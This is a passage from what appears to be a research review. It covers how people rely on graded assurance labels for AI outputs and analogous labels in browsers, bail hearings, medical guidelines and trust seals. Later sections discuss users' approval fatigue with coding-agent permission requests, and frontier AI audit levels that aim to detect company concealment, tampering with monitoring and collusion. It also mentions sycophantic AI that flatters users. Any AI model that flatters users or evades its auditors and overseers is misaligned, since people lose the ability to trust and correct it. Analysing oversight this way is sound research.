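Suppose people are choosing between two answers and initially disagree with the AI in 100 cases. Suppose also that a certificate makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right in 60 of those cases, they gain six correct answers and lose four. If it is right in only 40, they gain four and lose six. A certificate can therefore make people follow correct advice more often and still leave them with more wrong answers.

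In the study of the financial adviser, investment results also affected ratings more than labels did. After their first ratings, participants learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. Tausch and colleagues found that this news led to substantially different ratings of trust and dependability, while the kind of assurance made only a limited difference. But the proof covered whether the adviser took account of customers' preferences, and even a cautious investment can lose money. A loss was therefore not evidence against the proof, even if it was a fair reason to want a different adviser.

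*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured use rather than trust. People used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

An engineer with graded labels should pay close attention to which label a faulty script had. A bad script labelled "unverified" is no evidence against the proofs. But if a "proven" script writes outside its folder, something the proof depends on must be wrong, and the same fault could affect every other proven script. A large drop in trust would be reasonable after one such error, but it would usually be an overreaction after a single error in a tier that is only expected to have a low error rate.

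### Warnings that people accept but don't act on

Labels can change people's opinion of an AI without changing how much they follow it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter and agree with users. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a more explicit warning about either sycophancy or its impact.

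The basic notice had no significant effect on people's opinions. The explicit warnings made people see the AI as less objective and trust it less, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They had limited effect on how much the AI's advice influenced people and didn't reduce people's feeling that the AI understood and cared about them.

In the chemical plant simulation, by contrast, people who couldn't check obeyed nearly every red alarm. Those alarms showed which button to press, whereas someone who learns that an AI flatters its users still has to work out which parts of its advice to reject. A "failed" verdict would probably work better if it included the reason, such as the name of the file the script would overwrite.

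### Labels on AI-written code

Software developers resemble the engineer with the queue more than most participants in these studies do, because they usually review and approve each other's changes before those become part of a program. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review changes written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

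| Response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers suggest that the label "written by AI" makes reviewers more careful. Experiments that Rahman and colleagues cite support that idea less. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept revisions to code, some labelled as a person's work and some as an AI's. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

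In a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 students inspected and repaired code from a language model. Those who knew a model had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. The two experiments may have had different results because repairing code requires looking for faults, while someone who only has to accept or reject it can stop early. Approving scripts in a queue is more like accepting or rejecting code than repairing it.

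A label about authorship doesn't show how well anyone has checked the code, so it isn't an assurance label. It can prompt a reviewer to be careful, but it doesn't show where to look. There may also be no reviewer to see it, because Rahman and colleagues also cite studies of software projects in which many AI-written changes received no human review.

The checks people do make are often informal. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described how they had checked AI-generated code. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Running a script once can show that it works on one input, but would miss a rare file name that makes the script write its output to the customer database.

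Researchers' confidence in their own checks wasn't reliably related to the checking methods they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. "Checked by the user" would therefore be a poor assurance label, even if the user believed it.

### Showing the AI's own confidence

Some tools label parts of an answer instead of the whole. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it could write next, and a coding tool can highlight the parts of the output that had a low probability. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which this highlighting didn't change programmers' behaviour. They also report that cues flagging likely errors can direct programmers' attention to those errors.

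The difference makes sense, because a low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. A model might assign similar probabilities to the variable names "total" and "sum" when either would work. It might also assign a high probability to a common mistake. The highlighting could therefore show the model's probabilities accurately but be of little use for finding errors. A confidence display needs to reflect the chance that the code is wrong, and testing this requires comparing the highlights with actual mistakes.

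### Course materials with a "verified" label

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a label on AI output in real use. They followed two groups of 85 students who took the same first-year economics course in successive years. In the second year, the lecturer for one half of the course used AI to produce podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked everything against the course documents and corrected it before release. The materials were labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". The other half of the course had no such materials.

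Each half of the course was worth 50 marks in the final exam.

| | Average mark, first year | Average mark, second year | Below 30 marks, first year | Below 30 marks, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with the materials in the second year | 34.1 | 34.9 | 23.5% | 10.6% |
| Half without them | 35.9 | 34.3 | 7.1% | 18.8% |

Average marks in the half of the course with the materials rose by 2.3 relative to the other half, mostly because marks in the other half fell. The difference was no longer clearly significant once the researchers removed a few very low marks from the first year. The effect on weaker students was more robust. The share of marks below 30, an important grade boundary, fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the other half.

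Students may have moved revision time from one half to the other, which would produce the same pattern without any overall gain in learning. Dang and Nguyen point out that students who did well in one half also tended to do well in the other, and that this link didn't weaken in the second year, though a shift in revision time should have weakened it. They accept that this doesn't rule out the explanation.

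The study also can't isolate the effect of the label or the checking, because no group received the same materials unchecked, or checked but unlabelled. The students may have benefited simply from having podcasts and quizzes.

Interviews and feedback from 36 students suggest how they read the label. Dang and Nguyen conclude that it gave students a reason to engage with the materials without ending their scrutiny. One student said the label made them more critical, because they could ask deeper questions instead of wondering whether the facts were right. But another stopped listening for mistakes after learning about the verification, and a third was glad to focus on "understanding rather than fact-checking". The last two students were checking less, which was sensible if the assistant had caught the errors, but the exam results can't show how many errors remained.

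Producing and verifying each week's materials took about half an hour, or 2.5 hours over the five weeks. If all 85 students had instead spent ten minutes a week checking facts, they would have spent about 71 hours in total, and most of them knew less economics than the assistant. However, any error the assistant missed would reach every student. Dang and Nguyen also warn that the label could stay the same while the checks became cursory, for example if the amount of AI material grew faster than the time available to check it. They recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when.

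### Cheaper checks and judging first

Researchers have tried two main ways to stop people from accepting wrong AI advice. One is to make the advice easier to check. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which people solved mazes with help from an AI. O'Brien and colleagues summarize the finding this way: people rely more on AI when checking its output takes more effort. Explanations helped when they made a wrong answer easier to spot. Other experiments have found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more whether or not it is right, so an explanation that merely sounds convincing may do harm.

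The checking rule predicts the same response to cost. If a better display halves the cost of a check, the engineer's threshold falls from an error rate of 0.56% to 0.28%. Checking the proven tier is then worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.5%, because each check would cost $2.50 and save $4.50 on average. For a proven script, such a display could show the proof's assumptions and the files the script writes to, so the engineer wouldn't have to read all the code.

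The other approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision first, while others had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but they took more effort, and participants liked the most effective ones least.

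If the engineer had to judge all 1,000 scripts before seeing any verdicts, most of the time that the labels are meant to save would be lost. Judging first would work better for the random checks of the proven tier. If the tool hid the verdicts on those scripts and mixed them with scripts from other tiers, the engineer couldn't read them less carefully just because they were labeled "proven". With 30 such checks per 1,000 actions, this would add little work.

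Telling people to be careful is easier, but it can make them perform worse. In a more recent experiment, the quality of an AI's advice fell partway through. Participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. Both groups reported trusting the AI more after its advice got worse. Instructions to check everything don't help people decide which advice to reject, and checking takes attention away from the task.

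### Testing the full scale

None of these experiments gave overseers the full scale from "proven" to "failed". Tausch and colleagues tested a proof, but with lay investors and a single system. Pfeuffer used three grades, but asked participants only for their opinions of imaginary products. Singh and colleagues recorded developers' decisions about individual pieces of code, but the labels weren't grades. The best evidence about graded verdicts on single items still comes from research on likelihood alarms.

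A realistic experiment would be hard to run because errors in a good top tier are rare. Suppose 100 engineers each review 100 proven scripts, with the verdicts visible to only half of the engineers. At an error rate of 0.5%, each group would see only about 25 bad scripts. That is enough to distinguish a miss rate of 95% from one of 40%, as in the example of 1,000 actions, but not from one of 80%. Researchers could raise the error rate to 10% to get more data, but then the engineers would be right to check scripts in that tier, and the experiment would no longer test what happens when a label is nearly always correct.

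A company could get better data by adding a few scripts with known faults to a real queue, labelling them "proven" and counting how many the engineers catch. It would need a safeguard to stop those scripts from running, and would have to spread them over months so that the engineers didn't expect them. This would test the label and the overseer together. In interviews by Abdelwahab Gaballah, Cetinkaya and colleagues (also summarised by OwnYourAI), experts similarly argued that certification of medical AI should assess how well the doctor and the AI perform as a team, because a system that does well alone may still lead its users into mistakes.

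## Labels in everyday use in browsers, courts and medical guidelines

People have used some graded labels to make real decisions for years. Web browsers used to show one mark for an ordinary secure site and a more prominent one for a site whose owner had passed extra checks. Many American courts give judges a risk score for each person whose bail they have to set. When researchers compared behaviour with and without each kind of label, they found that web users hardly reacted to the loss of the more prominent mark, and that judges changed some decisions without any clear improvement in results. There is also evidence that the people who award labels don't always follow their own rules.

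### What a website certificate covers

A site that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, must present a certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority. To get an ordinary certificate, the site's owner only has to prove control of the domain, the registered name in the site's address. For an "extended validation" certificate, the authority also links the domain to a legal entity, such as a registered company. An extended validation certificate costs more and takes days or weeks to get.

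Browsers showed a padlock for an ordinary certificate. For an extended validation certificate, most also showed the company's legal name and country next to the address. A criminal could copy a bank's website exactly, but the certificate authority wasn't supposed to issue the criminal a certificate in the bank's name, so a careful customer could notice that the name was missing.

Neither certificate shows that the owner is honest. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues point out in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019) that extended validation isn't meant to verify that a company is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe to deal with. The legal name can also be unhelpful. The personal finance site Mint appeared as "Intuit Inc.", and someone had already shown that two companies in different jurisdictions could get certificates with the same name.

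### Removing the higher mark

Thompson and colleagues at Google tested whether people used the higher mark shown on sites with extended validation. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid it from a random 1% of users of the standard version of the Chrome browser, who saw only the padlock on those sites. Another 1% saw the usual display. Each group contained millions of browsers.

| Behaviour on sites with extended validation | Mark visible | Mark hidden | 95% confidence interval for the difference (percentage points) |
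|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Suggested card details accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Site information panel opened | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

People were just as willing to submit forms and fill in card details without the mark. The result for forms rules out a relative change of even 1%. The mark made people more likely to open the site information panel, but they rarely did anything there. Thompson and colleagues suggest that users were curious about the mark or clicked on it by accident.

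They also looked separately at 20 of the most popular sites with these certificates. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a difference at only one, where users without the mark visited an average of 14.3 pages, compared with 18.6 for users with it. They couldn't adjust this figure for how much each person browsed, so the difference may not mean much.

The sites in the experiment were genuine, so the users who carried on without the mark were right to. The experiment can't show how they would have behaved on a fake site with other suspicious features. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a missing company name might still have made somebody look harder at an odd address. But the mark was most needed against a copy with a convincing address, where users have little else to notice, and the experiment imitated that situation quite well.

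Surveys by the same researchers suggest that most people didn't notice the mark. The researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a login page for PayPal or HSBC, with the right country code next to the company's name, a wrong one or none. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group noticed anything odd about it, and one person who did notice still thought the page seemed legitimate.

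When people explained why they felt comfortable, 16% to 35% of each group mentioned the padlock or another sign of HTTPS, but no more than 2% mentioned extended validation. Those who mentioned HTTPS signs were relying on the lower tier for an assurance that only the higher tier offered. In an earlier laboratory study of online banking, however, all the participants entered their passwords even when the padlock was missing, so people may give the padlock as a reason for trusting a site without depending on it much.

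In another survey, Thompson and colleagues showed people a Google login page with a suspicious address and tried several ways of drawing attention to the part of the address that identified the site's owner. None made a significant difference. They conclude that full-page warnings are more promising than reassuring symbols, because a warning interrupts people, whereas people have to notice for themselves that a symbol is missing.

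### An accurate label that people ignored

Browser makers moved the extended validation details out of view. *Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019) describes Mozilla's plan for Firefox 70 to move them from the address bar to a panel that users could open. Chrome announced a similar change at about the same time. The certificates still worked, but Hunt explains in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that they had lost their visible indicator.

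Companies that sell certificates objected. *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* (Callan, 2019) calls extended validation a highly effective way to establish a site's identity. Callan worked for Sectigo, which sells these certificates. Sectigo's podcast *Root Causes 32* (2019) discusses research from two universities which found that sites with extended validation were much less likely to be involved in crimes such as phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving away passwords or card details.

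Both findings can be true, although Sectigo presented them as a paradox, because the universities' research concerns the label's accuracy and the Chrome experiment concerns its use. A criminal who needs a new fake site every few days won't wait weeks for a company check, so the higher tier could easily have had a low error rate, but that didn't help people who never looked at the label. The finding could still be useful to a program, such as a filter that decides which sites to examine first.

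### Why Google replaced the padlock

People noticed the browser padlock but read too much into it. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) announced that Chrome would replace it. The padlock had drawn attention to the extra protection of HTTPS when HTTPS was rare, but by 2023 HTTPS was the norm. Google had redesigned the icon in 2016 after finding that many users misunderstood it, but in its 2021 research only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant. According to the post, this confusion was harmful because nearly all phishing sites also used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock.

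Those padlocks were accurate, because a criminal who registers a misleading domain does control it, and the connection to it is encrypted. The mistake was reading "this connection is secure" as "this site is safe", just as it is a mistake to read "proven" as "safe" in the engineer's queue.

The padlock also became less informative as it spread, which can happen even when every padlock is awarded correctly. If 30% of honest sites and 3% of phishing sites have a padlock, seeing one makes the odds that a site is honest ten times as high. Once nearly all sites of both kinds have one, seeing it barely changes the odds.

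Chrome's new icon, a pair of sliders, arrived with version 117 in September 2023, according to Bitdefender. Google chose it partly because it doesn't suggest trustworthiness. TechSpot reported that Chrome would continue to warn users about insecure connections. In effect, Google stopped labelling the top tier and kept the label for failures. This makes sense when almost everything passes and a failure calls for action. It would suit the engineer's queue less well, because unverified actions need their own label.

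### Risk tiers in bail hearings

Bail labels grade risk rather than assurance. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. A risk assessment tool adds up points for things such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, then assigns a tier. "Low risk" is the nearest equivalent to "proven", since the judge has the least reason to intervene there. But it only means that people with similar records rarely got into trouble. Nobody has checked a claim about this defendant, so a low-risk defendant who commits a crime doesn't show that the label was wrong.

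Kentucky has used such tools since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed describes the version that took effect in March 2011, which gave each defendant up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A defendant with 6 points was therefore in the same tier as one with 13 points and a different tier from one with 5.

In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the assessment and made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) examined the effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. At first, judges substantially changed how they set bail, but the number of people they released rose only slightly, and missed court dates and crimes before trial rose a little with it. Over time, judges drifted back towards their old habits.

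A comparison over time can't fully separate the tool's effect from other changes, and the same law altered other parts of the criminal justice system. But similar effects have faded elsewhere. When a large Texas county introduced risk assessment overnight, bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied risk scores in the sentencing of people convicted of serious crimes. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

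This drift is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that people will rely on a label more as they get used to it.

### Information or protection from blame?

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses the same change in Kentucky to ask why judges responded at all. Recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, even though judges could already see the tool's predictions before the law changed. A label that works only by giving people information should make no difference when it is added to a prediction they already have.

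Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may be more forgiving if the judge followed an official recommendation, and less forgiving if the judge went against one. An engineer who approves a "proven" script may feel similarly protected. This could increase reliance even if the engineer's opinion of the script stays the same, and telling them the tier's true error rate wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

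Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they already favour. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. If people cite a label only when it supports their view, it has little influence on what they decide but can make the decision look better founded than it is. Interviews cannot show how often this happens.

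### The randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest evidence about bail comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which agreed to test a tool called the Public Safety Assessment before relying on it. The tool gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a separate warning for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local policy to produce a non-binding recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying anything.

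From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the bail hearings, and the court official setting bail saw the assessment only in those. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results after a two-year follow-up. When officials saw the assessment, their decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the official saw the assessment, compared with 58% when the official didn't. Most of the difference came from officials setting bail of $500 or less instead.

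Outcomes didn't improve. About 28% of people in the group with assessments were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest published analysis, uses interim data from 1,891 first arrests in the same trial to examine whether the assessment helped officials tell who would commit a new crime. This is hard to determine because, if an official requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after a signature bond. The engineer similarly never finds out about errors in scripts that nobody opens, though in the bail cases the information is missing because of the stricter decision.

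Randomisation gets around the problem. Suppose that, of every 100 people in each group, the same unknown number would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If 60 people in one group receive signature bonds and stay out of trouble, compared with 57 in the other, officials in the first group must have imposed three fewer unnecessary cash bails. The researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, which is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime. They can therefore compare the groups' total mistakes without knowing either total.

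They found no significant difference in mistakes. The numbers of decisions, which Ben-Michael and colleagues give in a 2024 preprint, help to explain why.

| The tool's recommendation | Official agreed without seeing it | Official agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

Officials mostly agreed with the lenient recommendation before they saw it, so seeing it could change few decisions. They rejected the strict recommendation almost half the time even when they saw it. Overall, they imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases without the assessment and 26% with it, so the assessment mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

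Officials seem to have been right not to follow the tool every time, since doing so would have produced considerably more unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that unaided officials did better than the tool alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better, and the tool wasn't clearly better at any ratio they tested. They describe these results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis, but the final report points the same way.

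### Why better labels might not have helped

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any effect. One is that the tool didn't separate people well. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score. Because the rates were similar across tiers, there was little reason to treat the tiers differently. These figures may slightly understate how well the tool worked, because they leave out people who were never released, some of whom may have been the riskiest.

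Their other explanation is that bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that having to pay bail, rather than being released on a signature bond, would stop only about 5% of people from doing something such as committing a crime or missing court. If that applies to people with a score of 5, bail would have changed the behaviour of fewer than one of the 13 extra people in every 100 who had to pay it. Even an excellent label can't improve results much if the available actions make little difference. An engineer's checks are more useful in this respect, because rejecting a bad script prevents the damage.

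Other courts may be different. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges also frequently overrode an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The studies used different tools and methods, so they don't contradict each other. Judges who ignore a label may know something it leaves out, or they may be wrong, and the override rate alone can't show which.

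### When panels break their own rules

Overseers can also go wrong because whoever awards the label has been too generous. In medicine, emergencies are only one of five situations in which GRADE allows a strong recommendation on evidence of low or very low certainty:

- The patient's life is at risk and the treatment might save it.
- The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is certain, as with whole-body scans to look for cancer in healthy people. The panel can then strongly advise against the treatment.
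- Two treatments may be equally good, and one is clearly less harmful or less expensive.
- Two treatments are clearly equally good, and one may be more harmful.
- The treatment might cause a catastrophe, even though the evidence for this is weak.

In all five cases, the choice is fairly clear even though the facts are uncertain. An audit therefore has to count the strong recommendations that rest on weak evidence and check how many are justified by one of these cases.

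*UpToDate adherence to GRADE criteria for strong recommendations* (Agoritsas, Merglen and colleagues, 2017) covers the graded recommendations in UpToDate, an online reference that many doctors consult while treating patients. Of the 9,451 graded recommendations, 6,501 were strong. Only 13% of the strong ones rested on high-certainty evidence, and 29.5% (1,917) rested on low-certainty evidence. The researchers examined a random sample of 349 from the low-certainty group.

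| Verdict on strong recommendations with low-certainty evidence | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted one of the five situations | 204 | 58.5% |
| Was a statement of good practice that needed no grade | 47 | 13.5% |
| The evidence deserved a higher grade | 38 | 10.9% |
| The recommendation should have been weak | 60 | 17.2% |

If the sample is representative, about 330 of UpToDate's strong recommendations, or one in 20, should have been labelled weak for this reason. That share is much less alarming than 29.5%. It measures how often the editors broke the rules, so it doesn't show how many of the recommendations were bad for patients. The auditors didn't look for mistakes among strong recommendations with better evidence, so the total number of undeserved "strong" labels could be higher.

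*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) also reports this combination in Ireland's national clinical guidelines, so it isn't limited to one publisher. A doctor who sees it should look for the panel's reason and, if the panel gives none, treat the recommendation as weak.

### National uptake of WHO recommendations

Generous grading matters more if people act on the grade, as doctors often did in randomised trials. In *Strength of recommendations in WHO guidelines using GRADE was associated with uptake in national policy*, Nasser, Cooke and colleagues (2015) studied the officials who write national guidelines. They took the 109 strong and 49 conditional (weak) recommendations in eight World Health Organization guidelines on HIV and tuberculosis from 2009 to 2013, and checked which ones appeared in 44 national guidelines from 20 low- and middle-income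 countries in Africa and Southeast Asia.

Countries adopted 82% of the strong recommendations and 61% of the conditional ones, which implies that the odds of adoption were about 2.9 times as high for strong recommendations. After adjustment for the quality of the evidence, the odds ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.7). Countries were also more likely to adopt recommendations backed by better evidence, whatever their strength. National officials therefore seem to have used both of GRADE's scales, which is some support for keeping them separate.

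The WHO didn't assign the grades at random, though. Strong recommendations may also be easier to carry out or more likely to attract donor money, and either would increase adoption even if nobody read the label. The study also can't show whether countries adopted the right conditional recommendations. The best choice under a conditional recommendation depends on local circumstances, so a country that adopted all of them would probably be making a mistake. An average of 61% is compatible with countries having thought about which ones to adopt.

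### How a seal can attract the wrong applicants

A label can mislead people if untrustworthy applicants want it most. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared websites that had a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with websites in general. Edelman judged the sites' trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as harmful downloads and junk email. About 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites tested. The gap remained among more complex commercial sites, so simple personal pages, which rarely do any harm or apply for seals, don't fully explain it.

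A well-known shop with loyal customers gains little from a seal, but a site with something to hide may gain a lot. If the issuer doesn't check applicants thoroughly, an unusually large share of the holders will be bad sites, even though the seal didn't make them worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how strict the issuer of a seal has to be. Suppose there are 10,000 sites, of which 250 are bad, and that 20% of bad sites apply for a seal but only 10% of honest ones do. That makes 50 bad applicants and 975 honest ones. If the issuer accepts them all, the seal is misleading, because 4.9% of sites with it are bad, compared with 2.2% of those without it. If the issuer catches half of the bad applicants, the figure is 2.5% in both groups and the seal is uninformative. The issuer has to catch more than half before customers have a reason to prefer a site with the seal.

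Extended validation seems to have had the opposite selection effect, because the checks were a particular nuisance for criminals. The engineer's tool avoids selection effects as long as it checks every script. But if the agent's developers could choose which scripts to submit for a "proven" label, the engineer would need to know how they chose. The same applies to the seals on AI products that experiments found to raise people's trust, since the companies that apply for them may not be typical.

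Edelman's figures are old and come from one issuer with lax checks. Customers could not easily have discovered the pattern themselves, because that required testing sites with and without the seal by the same method. If an issuer publishes only the number of seals it has awarded, customers cannot tell whether its seal is like TRUSTe's.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

The closest everyday equivalent to the engineer's queue is the permission request. A coding agent asks its user before taking an action that could cause damage, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. The company worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

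That is plausible, but the figure doesn't establish it, because reviewers with the same approval rate could catch very different numbers of errors. In the earlier example, 33 of 1,000 actions are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would approve 967, or 96.7%. A reviewer who approves 93% rejects 70. An overly cautious reviewer might reject all 33 wrong actions and 37 sound ones, while a reviewer who rejects 70 at random would catch only about two wrong actions.

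People also reject requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds about the task. And the requests aren't a fair sample of the agent's actions, because users can give standing permission for kinds of action they consider harmless. A high approval rate does show that most interruptions didn't change what happened, which is a good reason to ask whether so many are necessary. Each one takes time and may make the user less attentive to the next.

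Experienced users often stop answering requests individually. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. For code that the user can easily restore, interrupting when needed may be a better use of time than approving every step. It is a bad way to supervise a payment or the deletion of a database, because stepping in after the action is too late.

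Approval rates would be more informative if companies published them by type of request. If users approve 93% of requests to run a test and 93% of requests to delete a folder, they probably aren't reading the requests. If the figures are 99% and 60%, users are at least noticing what the agent wants to do. To find out whether users reject the right requests, companies would still have to compare the rejections with the requests that turned out to be harmful.

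## Graded assurance proposed for AI systems

Since January 2026, researchers have proposed several graded verdicts specifically for AI. The main ones grade quite different things, and nobody seems to have tested them on the people meant to act on them.

| Scheme | What a tier grades | Who awards it | Who is meant to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4 | How much an audit of an AI company could have uncovered | An outside auditor | Regulators, investors, insurers and customers |
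| Verification Autonomy Levels, L0 to L5 | What a method of checking can guarantee | Anyone who works through a fixed set of questions | People who buy or deploy AI with built-in checks |
| Approved, conditional or rejected | The share of simulated tests that a business agent passed | Testing software | Software that controls deployment, plus a person if the verdict is "conditional" |

### Four levels of audit

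Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable AI systems. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, so it grades evidence, as GRADE's certainty ratings do. An auditor could in principle conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A reader therefore learns as little about safety from "AAL-3" alone as from "a SIL 3 pump".

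| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between the documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems in anything not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
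| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

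Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to the costs.

The levels differ most in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the model under audit is the one customers use, but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively lying.

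AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. For instance, the auditor could account for the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical reader still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 assumes a well-funded company that is determined to cheat. Auditors might destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering and pay whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. In their summary, auditors at this level can rule out significant deception, but their detailed description allows for evasion by entirely new methods. The detailed version is more believable, and the difference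 shows how easily an exception gets lost when someone shortens a description of a top tier.

### Only the lower levels are available

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies, such as those that have recently produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026. If significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

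Companies therefore can't yet get the levels designed to detect deliberate deception. AAL-2 is the highest grade available for now, and readers may treat it as a top tier even though it assumes the company is honest.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a clean report might reduce the risk of a hidden problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 companies have a serious safety problem that outsiders don't know about. If an AAL-1 audit would find two of the 10 problems, a clean AAL-1 report reduces the chance that a company has such a problem from 10% to 8.2%. If an AAL-2 audit would find six, a clean report reduces it to 4.3%. If all 10 companies are deliberately hiding their problems, an AAL-1 audit may find none of them, in which case a clean report leaves the chance at 10%.

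The higher level could still be good value. In this example, AAL-2 audits find four more problems per 100 companies than AAL-1 audits. If each AAL-2 audit costs $500,000 more, that is $12.5 million for each extra problem found. A serious failure at a leading AI company could easily cost more than that.

### How a sound audit can mislead

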